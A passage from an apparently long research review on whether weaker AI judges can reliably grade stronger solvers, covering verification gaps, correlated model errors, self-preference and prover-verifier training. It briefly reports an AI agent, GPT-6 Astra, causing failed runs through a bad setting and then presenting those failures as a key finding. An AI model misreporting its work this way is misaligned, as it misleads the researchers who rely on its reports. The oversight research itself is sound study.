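That goes too far, because a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can be small even when the practical effect is large. If a judge solves 70 percent of questions and misgrades 10 percent of the answers to those and 30 percent of the answers to the rest, the correlation is only 0.25, even though its error rate is three times as high on questions it can't solve. On MMLU-Pro the correlation was positive for all eleven judges, between 0.13 and 0.29.

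The check also doesn't rule out difficulty as the cause. It accounts for whether the solver's answer was right, but the questions a judge fails are still harder on average and may have longer calculations or more tempting wrong answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a case with the same ambiguity. Three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part of a Polish legal exam, where the examiners expected more than 90 percent. A model's grades also differed substantially from the examiners' grades. The models may not have known enough law to grade, or the exam may be hard both to pass and to grade.

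The main comparisons in *No Free Labels* and *Do Before You Judge* are between different groups of questions. A better test would compare how judges that can solve a question and judges that can't grade the same answer to it, adjusting for each judge's general grading ability.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose that the judge answer the question before it sees the solver's work, then use its own answer as the reference. On MMLU-Pro, this raised scores to between 0.78 and 0.97 where the judge was right and the solver wrong, but lowered them where the judge's own answer was wrong. Overall, it helped judges that could answer more than about half the questions, a threshold the researchers expect to vary between datasets. The method ties the grade more closely to the judge's own answer, so the view that a judge can grade only what it could solve is more accurate for judges that use the method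 than for those that don't.

### Comparing whole models

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) assumed in *JudgeBench* that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept the ones it answered correctly only some of the time, and made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o chose the correct answer in 56.6 percent of the pairs and solved 54.6 percent of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B had judging accuracy within a percentage point of their solving accuracy, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's judging accuracy was 7 points higher than its solving accuracy.

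The results varied much more by subject than the overall scores suggest. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, by 5 to 27 points, and judged code worse than they wrote it, by 14 to 38 points, though there were only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs. The mathematics result is consistent with the view, because a judge choosing between two answers can guess. GPT-4o solved 59 percent of the mathematics questions. If it had judged those correctly and guessed consistently on the rest, it would have scored about 79 percent, and it actually scored 75. The coding result again shows that being able to solve a problem is not enough to judge answers to it. Claude solved 88 percent of the coding problems but picked the correct program in only 64 percent of the pairs.

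One result counts against the view. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to score answers judged 62.3 percent of these pairs correctly, more than GPT-4o, which wrote them and is a far stronger solver. The comparison slightly favours the small model, because it scored each answer separately and so couldn't contradict itself when the order changed. Still, Tan and colleagues take the result as a sign that developers can train a weak model to judge a stronger one.

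Newer models score higher on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues later reported 80.9 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. Wizwand's *LLM-as-a-Judge on JudgeBench*, a less authoritative collection of scores, lists DeepSeek-V3 at 84.2 percent in January 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page, which covers 19 models, still classes the test as unsaturated.

More recent rankings suggest a weaker link between solving and judging. *RankJudge* (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.7 eleventh as a judge of conversations, below the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 rose to third when it wrote the test conversations itself, so its low rank depended partly on the material. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B was no worse than Opus 4.7 at deciding whether a proof should pass, at about a hundredth of the cost, though Opus's scores followed human scores more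 closely. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), reasoning models as small as Qwen3-8B outperformed some non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters. That may be because the reasoning models are also better at solving coding problems, despite being smaller.

Comparing models' overall performance can neither confirm nor refute this view. A generally better model may be better at both solving and judging even if neither ability depends on the other. A judge that is worse at solving overall than the model it grades may still be able to solve every question it grades correctly.

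### Parity and below

The view's predictions depend on which questions each model gets wrong. The earlier illustration with four-option questions assumed that the models' errors were independent. Suppose instead that both models find the same questions hard. Out of 100 questions, the judge solves the easiest 60, and the solver solves the easiest 40, 60, 80 or 95. The judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. When both are wrong, they might pick among the three wrong options at random or always make the same mistake.

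| Solver's accuracy | Capability gap | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (random mistakes) | Gain in points | Wrong answers accepted (same mistakes) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | 100% | 22% | +35 | 67% | +10 |
| 60% | 0 | 100% | 33% | +22 | 100% | 0 |
| 80% | −20 | 75% | 33% | +10 | 100% | −5 |
| 95% | −35 | 63% | 33% | +2 | 100% | −3 |

A judge at least as strong as the solver accepts every correct answer, because it can solve everything the solver can. A weaker judge rejects some correct answers on the hard questions that give the solver its advantage. The same effect led a weaker judge to rank a better solver below a worse one in the example from Dorner and colleagues.

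When the judge is no stronger than the solver, it also can't solve any question that the solver gets wrong. It can still catch an error, but only if its own wrong answer differs from the solver's. If the two models always make the same mistakes, the filter is useless when they are equally strong and harmful when the judge is weaker. A weaker judge that accepted the solver's answer whenever it couldn't solve the question itself would neither help nor harm.

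Real models don't fail in such a neat order, so any decline should be gradual. Krumdick and colleagues expect a weaker judge's ratings to become steadily less informative as the gap between judge and solver grows, but they sorted their results by whether the judge had solved each question, not by the size of that gap. The clearest evidence against the view would be a judge that repeatedly fails to solve a question but rejects a wrong answer to it by identifying the actual mistake.

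## The view that checking is easier than solving

If checking takes less ability than solving, a judge could catch mistakes in work it couldn't have produced. Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 needs 23 divisions if they try the prime numbers in order. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, a computer can run a set of tests in seconds on a program that took days to write.

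### What makes a check cheap

Checking a product or testing a program is easy because the judge needs only the question, the answer and any tests that come with them. The judge follows a fixed procedure, so it doesn't have to devise an approach. One wrong digit in the product, or one failed test, is enough to reject the answer. Passing is weaker evidence of correctness for a program than for a product, since a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests. A judge can also check each line of a long calculation using only the lines before it.

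A clinical argument has some of these features. If a solver multiplies 15 mg per kilogram by a weight of 70 kg and writes 1,500 mg, the judge can redo the multiplication and get 1,050 mg. The judge can also notice if the solver assumes a normal temperature when the question gives 39°C. But nothing in the question shows whether 15 mg per kilogram is the right dose for that drug. The false premise in the radial path would also pass these checks.

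*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates the advantage of checking a computation from the advantage of checking a fact. Checking a fact is easier than recalling it, much as picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it. In medicine, much of the case for a weaker judge depends on whether models can recognise a true premise that they can't recall.

### The generation-verification gap

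Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a solver's answers improve when a judge filters them. The solver writes many answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the researchers keep those above a threshold. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. For a judge that accepts or rejects, this is the verifier gain worked out separately for each question and then averaged. (It is not the capability gap.)

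Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 90 to 95 percent, the gap is 5 points and the relative gap is 50 percent.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question and had the judge score each answer once. All the models were base models, with no further training to follow instructions. On school and competition mathematics, the larger models generally gained from checking their own answers, while the smallest gained nothing under almost all scoring methods. When one model judged another, this gain, or gap, grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the solver. As with any verifier gain, a smaller gap doesn't show that the judges graded stronger solvers less accurately. Still, they warn that when a smaller model checks a larger one, a positive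 gap "cannot always be assured".

The gap almost vanished on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered correctly 41 percent of the time, and filtering improved this by at most 0.3 points. The researchers attribute this to a model having either learned a fact or not, so that checking adds little. Another possibility is that the samples lacked variety. Filtering helps only on questions where the solver gives both right and wrong answers, and a model may repeat the same wrong answer to a factual question almost every time.

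A check can be simple to describe and still be too hard for a weak model to carry out reliably. In a 4-by-4 Sudoku, the judge only has to confirm that each of the 12 rows, columns and boxes contains the numbers 1 to 4. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 percent, but it barely helped the three smaller Qwen-2 models.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Davidson and colleagues tested factual checking more directly by training eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could supply each fact, accept a true statement of it and reject a false one. The models consistently learned to verify facts before they could supply them. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined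 more slowly.

They found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with real facts. When the model was asked for the final score of a professional basketball game from around 2013, it was right 50 percent of the time. When it was shown scores instead, it accepted 80 percent of the true ones and rejected 88 percent of the false ones.

These figures are hard to explain if a judge can grade only what it could solve. If GPT-5.4 made no mistakes in checking the half of the games it could recall, it must have accepted 60 percent of the true scores and only 24 percent of the false ones for the other half. If it did make mistakes there, it must have done even better on the rest. The estimate has a margin of error, and the model might have recalled some of the missed scores on another try, but the difference between the two acceptance rates is large.

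The two studies may disagree because they used different wrong answers. In Song and colleagues' test, the model judged its own answers, and a model is likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible. In the basketball test, the researchers supplied the false scores. A weak judge grading a different solver may perform somewhere between these two cases, depending on how many mistakes the two models share.

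Checking can be less reliable than answering when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues retrained models on new versions of the invented facts, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers when checking. Medical guidance also changes, so a judge might approve an outdated dose that it would no longer recommend.

### Combining many weak judges

If one judge's errors are partly random, a group of judges should do better. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 judges, some of them prompted language models and others reward models, which are trained to give answers a numerical score. (They use "generation-verification gap" for the accuracy still lost compared with a perfect choice, so for them a small gap is good.)

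The judges varied widely in quality, so the method, called Weaver, gives the better ones more weight. It estimates their quality mostly from how often they agree. Suppose judges A, B and C are right 90, 80 and 60 percent of the time and make their errors independently. A and B will give the same verdict 74 percent of the time, A and C 58 percent, and B and C 56 percent. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of the same quantity for each judge's accuracy:

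- A and B: 0.48 = 0.8 × 0.6
- A and C: 0.16 = 0.8 × 0.2
- B and C: 0.12 = 0.6 × 0.2

Multiplying 0.48 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.12 gives 0.64, the square of 0.8. If A is better than chance, its accuracy must be 90 percent, which we can work out without an answer key. Weaver solves a more general version of these equations, but it also needs labels for about 1 percent of the questions to estimate how many answers are correct overall.

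The solver, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Average accuracy on the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
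| Perfect choice | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weighting the judges equally barely improved on the first answer, while Weaver achieved most of the possible gain. But the judges had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and some were as large as the solver, so the result is weaker evidence about groups in which every judge is much less capable than the solver. In a smaller version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and no judge was larger than 8 billion parameters. Weaver reached 70.0 percent there, compared with 57.2 percent for choosing the most common answer.

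Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. On held-out data from the same test sets, it kept about 98 percent of Weaver's accuracy. This model only outputs scores, so a judge doesn't need to be able to solve a problem itself, although this one learned to score from the larger judges.

The agreement method assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Judges that share a false belief agree more often, so the method overestimates their accuracy. In the experiments, each extra judge helped less than the one before, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

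### Letting the judge reason longer

A single judge can also improve by working more carefully. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested this on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which the judge must find the first wrong step, if there is one. The judge examined each step separately, with the earlier steps as context, instead of reading the whole solution at once. In some runs it did this eight times and took a majority vote. The scores below are F1, which falls when a judge misses errors or raises false alarms.

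| Judge | Whole solution, once | Whole solution, eight votes | Each step, once | Each step, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |

Checking each step improved scores more than voting did and used a similar amount of compute. With both methods combined, the 32-billion-parameter judge beat a 72-billion-parameter process reward model, which scored 78.3. Step-by-step checking raised the score of the weakest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, only from 14.8 to 22.1, so the extra checking didn't make up for a lack of basic skill.

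Mathematics suits this method because the information needed to check a step is mostly on the page. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had 14 models answer factual questions from memory with different amounts of reasoning. For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve the answers. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models process) with almost no change in accuracy. Some models gave more wrong answers, mostly because they attempted questions they had previously declined. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, invented supporting details for its first guess and grew more confident in it.

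Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit. Once training ends, a model that consults no outside source can't gain information about a fact by reasoning longer or by sampling more answers. If m answers are equally likely and the model holds I bits of information about which is right, its chance of error is at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,024 possible answers, log₂ m is 10, so a model that holds 3 bits of information will be wrong at least 60 percent of the time, however long it reasons.

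The theorem is about answering, but it also implies a limit on judging. If a judge learned nothing in training about where the radial nerve runs, extra reasoning can't help it separate the axillary path from the radial path, unless the solver's wording provides a clue. Repeated votes by the same judge have the same limit. A group of different models can do better because one may have learned facts that another didn't, which may explain part of Weaver's gain on science questions. But more votes or tokens can't supply a fact that none of them learned.

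Longer reasoning and voting therefore help when a judge has the information but uses it unreliably. In the basketball test and similar ones, more reasoning didn't meaningfully improve overall checking accuracy, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Being able to look up missing facts does help. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy on hard research questions from 41.2 to 53.0 percent. Without the tool, accuracy stayed the same despite nearly 20 times as much reasoning. Some medical judges search the literature for the same reason.

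### Training solvers to write checkable solutions

Another approach keeps the judge small and changes the solver. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), after finding that training a solver only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check within 45 seconds.

Researchers trained a solver and a small judge through a game. They first trained the judge to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers. They then trained the solver in two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that convinced the judge and in the other for wrong solutions that did. In the next round, they trained a new judge on the solver's latest solutions, including the deliberately wrong ones. Ideally, the result is complete, meaning that the solver's solutions are correct and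 the judge accepts them, and sound, meaning that no solver of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted.

Over several rounds, the judges became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solver's work more accurately. The method worked with judges trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solver's compute. It failed with a judge trained with a ten-thousandth, which may have been too weak to check anything, and with a judge equal to the solver. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the equal judge failed because a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge like itself, but they couldn't rule out poor training settings.

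Training the solver to write clearer solutions lowered its accuracy to about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent when it was trained only for correctness. This loss is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of it by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that a small judge can check it, keeping the same final answer. Accuracy was 56.9 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver alone and 22.3 percent for their version of the older game. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

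Both experiments used school mathematics, where a clearer layout can expose a mistake. A clearer layout wouldn't help a judge that lacks the relevant medical information detect a false medical premise.

### What the view predicts at parity

If checking is easier than solving, a judge that is as strong as the solver, or somewhat weaker, should still accept right answers more often than wrong ones. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* includes a small test in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote eight solutions to each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition and then judged its own solutions. Using these judgments to choose a solution raised accuracy from 50.0 percent to 66.7 or 73.3 percent, depending on which text the model judged. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 83.3 percent. Taking the most common answer might have produced some of this gain without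 a judge.

The basketball figures show what the view would mean for facts. Suppose a judge had GPT-5.4's rates. At parity, where the solver, like the judge, is right 50 percent of the time, 87 percent of accepted answers would be correct. If the solver were right 80 percent of the time, a capability gap of −30 points, 96 percent of accepted answers would be correct and about half of rejected answers would be wrong. A rejection would then be a good reason to have a person check the answer, but not to discard it.

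These predictions assume that a stronger solver's mistakes are as easy to recognise as the researchers' false scores. On this view, a judge should therefore be able to lag furthest behind the solver and still be useful in arithmetic and in code with good tests. In medicine, a judge without outside sources should stay useful only where it can recognise facts it can't recall.

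## The view that shared mistakes matter more than rank

A judge can't recognise a premise as false if it learned the same falsehood in training. On this view, a rating is useful when the judge makes its mistakes on different questions from the solver, whichever of the two is stronger.

### The same gap with different overlap

The earlier illustration had 1,500 four-option questions, a solver that is right on 80 percent of them, and a judge that is right on 60 percent and accepts any answer matching its own. When the two made their errors independently, 95 percent of the accepted answers were right. Suppose instead that the judge picks the same wrong option as the solver on all 300 questions the solver gets wrong, and is also wrong on 300 others. It then accepts 900 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and the 300 answers it rejects are all right. Only 75 percent of the accepted answers are right,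 compared with 80 percent if the judge had accepted every answer.

| Judge's accuracy | Where the judge is wrong | Answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Only where the solver is right | 600 | 100% |
| 60% | Independently of the solver | 760 | 95% |
| 60% | Wherever the solver is wrong, choosing wrong options at random | 1,000 | 90% |
| 60% | Wherever the solver is wrong, choosing the same wrong option | 1,200 | 75% |
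| 90% | Only where the solver is wrong, choosing the same wrong option | 1,350 | 89% |

The four judges with 60 percent accuracy all have a capability gap of −20 points, yet the accuracy of the answers they accept ranges from 75 to 100 percent. The judge in the bottom row is more accurate than the solver, but its accepted answers are less reliable than those of the independent judge, which is 30 points less accurate. (It does accept far more of them.)

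Overlap makes no difference to someone who always overrides the solver when the two disagree. Whether that pays still depends only on rank.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

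More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the Stanford questions, agreement was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while being from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, higher accuracy added about 5 points, less than being from the same company (7) or having the same architecture (8).

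In the illustration, if the judge fails every question that the solver fails, the filter stops helping once the two choose the same wrong option on 75 percent of those questions. At the Stanford average of 60 percent, it would still raise accuracy from 80 to 83 percent. The overlap may be higher in some subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At that rate, the filter would lower accuracy to 78 percent. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on those legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

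Two models can choose the same wrong option without sharing a false belief, for example because almost any model is likely to choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models agree on wrong answers to the same question. This helps to explain why the pair agrees, but a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will accept the wrong answer whatever the reason.

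If the answer key is wrong on a question, two models that both choose the correct option appear to make the same mistake. This would inflate measured agreement on errors most among accurate models, because they have fewer real errors.

### Whether stronger models are converging

Raw agreement is hard to compare between pairs, since two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for this, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

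CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probability each gives to each option and averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that have the same accuracies and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For the solver and the 60 percent judge, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.507. If the judge shares all of the solver's mistakes, the two agree on 80 percent of the questions and CAPA is 0.59. CAPA is 0 if their errors are independent and −0.22 if the judge errs only where the solver is right.

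CAPA can also be well above zero when two models fail on the same questions but choose their wrong options at random. It is 0.32 for the judge in the table's third row, whose ratings are still useful. A high score therefore doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from identical wrong answers, which harm a filter most.

Goel and colleagues took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and averaged each model's CAPA with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Faulty answer keys could account for some of it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result is weak evidence about whether today's strongest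 systems are still converging. If they are, developers will have fewer judges that make different mistakes.

### Judges from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues tested whether judges do better on solvers unlike themselves. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including base models and models with further training. The nine problem sets covered logic, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school mathematics, competition mathematics, common sense, graduate science, and academic knowledge in the sciences and social sciences. Each judge read a problem and a solver's answer, reasoned about it, and marked the answer correct or incorrect.

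For the main comparison, Lu and colleagues had 21 models with further training judge their own answers, answers from other models in their family (such as a larger Llama model judging a smaller one), and answers from other families. The gain from judging was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Better solvers also gained no more from judging their own answers than weaker solvers did.

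To measure similarity directly, the researchers took 12 of the models and converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated how close the judge's and solver's solutions were for 24 pairs within families and 108 pairs across families. Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. In the cross-family pairs, the gain fell as similarity rose, but within families it was too small to show a clear trend.

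Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training, which improved their accuracy as solvers by an average of 8.2 and 35.4 percent, respectively. After training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging themselves, but they became more useful as judges of other model families. This improvement was especially strong for the Qwen3 models.

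One proposed reason is that the trained solvers already check their work without being told to. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses an error on its first check is likely to miss it again on a second, whereas a different model might catch it. This remains a hypothesis, because the four families differ in many other ways and a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

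Some of the advantage of judging other families probably comes from differences in solver strength. When a strong model judges itself, there are few errors to remove. Other families include many weaker solvers, for which the same judge usually has a larger gain. The higher false positive rates are better evidence of shared mistakes, because they don't depend on how many errors the solver makes. But a strong solver's few errors tend to be on hard questions, where even an unrelated judge might miss them.

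Lu and colleagues ran another check that reduces this problem. They measured similarity by the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text, then subtracted each solver's average across judges, so the check mostly compares different judges of the same solver. Judges that assigned the text a higher probability still accepted more wrong answers, although the judges' abilities could still differ.

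In all three settings, gains were larger on logic puzzles, Sudoku and mathematics than on tests of common sense or specialised knowledge. Lu and colleagues argue that checking an answer on those tests takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. Choosing a judge from another family may therefore help less in medicine than in mathematics, unless that judge knows the missing fact.

### Judges and their own answers

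Overlap in mistakes is greatest when a model judges itself, and many studies have found that models favour their own answers. This preference may be justified if those answers are better. To distinguish justified preference from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven judges each compared their own answer with an answer from one of seven other models, without being told which model wrote which, and judged each pair in both orders.

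Chen and colleagues then looked at pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. They call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it is not. The legitimate ratio is the share of a judge's preferences for its own answers that are legitimate. The harmful propensity is how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong.

Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of about 97 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but a harmful propensity of 86 percent. Both figures can be high because the model's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is the correct one in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and it prefers that answer in 930 of them. If it also prefers its own answer in 34 of the 40 pairs where it is wrong, then its answer is correct in about 96 percent of the cases where it prefers it, yet it still prefers its own answer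 85 percent of the time when it is wrong. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the model's measured harmful propensity was 73 percent.

Across the eleven judges, better solvers tended to have a higher harmful propensity, most clearly in mathematics and factual knowledge. They also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between solving and judging accuracy. But part of that relationship is automatic. In the illustration, a judge that always chose its own answer would be right in 96 percent of the pairs without checking anything. The correlations are therefore weak evidence that good solvers are good at checking other models' work.

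Reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful propensity, and models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. The relative improvement was smaller on MMLU than in mathematics or programming, as expected if some of the errors came from missing facts.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. Even a leading model can overlook its own error. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

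A model's preference for its own work doesn't always come from shared mistakes, since the model may also favour a familiar style. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. But stories have no correct answer, so this finding is little evidence of how many errors a related judge would miss.

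### When more votes add little

If dependent errors make a single judge less useful, they also limit the benefit of asking several judges, or one judge several times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested both approaches on LLMBar, 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, chose the better response 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

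Those three figures don't show that dependence prevented an improvement. Majority voting amplifies whatever a judge does most often, so if a judge is right 46.3 percent of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right only 43.1 percent of the time. The estimates of dependence are more informative. The correlation between whether two votes by the same judge on the same question were right was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

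Yang and colleagues used these correlations to predict the accuracy of each jury, assuming that a judge's chance of being right varies from question to question. On LLMBar, the typical prediction was off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence. The next table applies their formula to an invented judge that is right 70 percent of the time.

| Correlation between votes | Accuracy with one vote | Accuracy with five votes |
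|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.68 | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Juries that mixed model families under the same prompt also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but that is true for people too.

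Dependence doesn't make every group of judges useless, as Weaver's results showed.

### Separating similarity from the gap

As a solver catches up with its judge, the two models may also become more alike. Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors when they are similar in size or both accurate. If the judge's ratings then become less useful, either the smaller capability gap or the greater similarity could be responsible.

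Goel and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of shared mistakes from that of rank. They had nine judges, who were given no reference answers, mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. They measured accuracy and similarity using multiple-choice versions of the questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51 percent versus 41 percent).

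Goel and colleagues then controlled for the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers, which, for a given judge, also holds the capability gap constant. The correlation between similarity and the share of answers accepted was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. The gap therefore doesn't fully explain the association between similarity and ratings.

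A judge may accept more right answers from a similar solver as well as more wrong ones, and the share of answers accepted doesn't separate the two. The result also doesn't establish cause, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares models of similar size from different families. The judge model reads the solver's answer, and the researchers calculate how improbable the answer's words are under the judge, without asking it for a verdict. The score is the chance that a wrong answer looks more improbable than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU the average score was 0.73, and the correlation between a solver-judge pair's score and its capability gap was only 0.11.

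Gorbett and Jana conclude that on knowledge questions the judge needs only a different architecture, not greater strength. But they tested only about 15 pairs on MMLU, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. In the same-size pairs they highlight across their tests, the judge was also 7 to 21 points more accurate than the solver, so those results don't show what happens when the two are equally accurate.

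A better test would take several judges with the same accuracy but different amounts of overlap with the solver, have them grade the same answers, and measure their true and false positive rates. Two comparisons in Gorbett and Jana's results are a partial version of this test, because they use two judges on the same small solver, Llama-1B. On trivia questions without supporting text, Llama-3-8B scored 0.938 as a judge and Qwen-7B scored 0.738. Llama-3-8B is from the solver's own family, so its higher score counts against the view that similarity matters most, but it was also more accurate on these questions (67 percent versus 59 percent). On school mathematics, Qwen-7B was 29 points more accurate than Llama-3-8B and came from a different family from the solver, so both rank and dissimilarity should have made it the better judge, but it scored 0.652 and Llama-3-8B scored 0.653.

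## What happens to error detection as the solver gets stronger

Researchers can also test the explanations by using the same judge and questions with different solvers, so that the judge's ability to solve the questions stays constant. If the judge grades by comparing answers with its own, it should accept more of a stronger solver's wrong answers only if they match its own more often, whereas a judge that checks the work may also accept more of them because the mistakes are harder to see.

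### Fifteen models in both roles

In the main experiment in *Variation in Verification*, 15 models each served as both solver and judge: GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 problems from eight mathematics sets, 1,196 from MMLU-Pro, and 901 from three sets on logic, careful reading and graduate science. Each solver answered every problem 64 times. The judges read eight of those answers, half of them correct where possible, and reasoned in writing before marking each one correct or incorrect without a reference answer.

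Stronger solvers fail on fewer problems, so comparing all their errors would mix the effect of the solver with the effect of the problems. To avoid this, the researchers compared wrong answers only on problems that every solver got wrong at least once, and drew one wrong answer per solver for each problem. They did the same for right answers.

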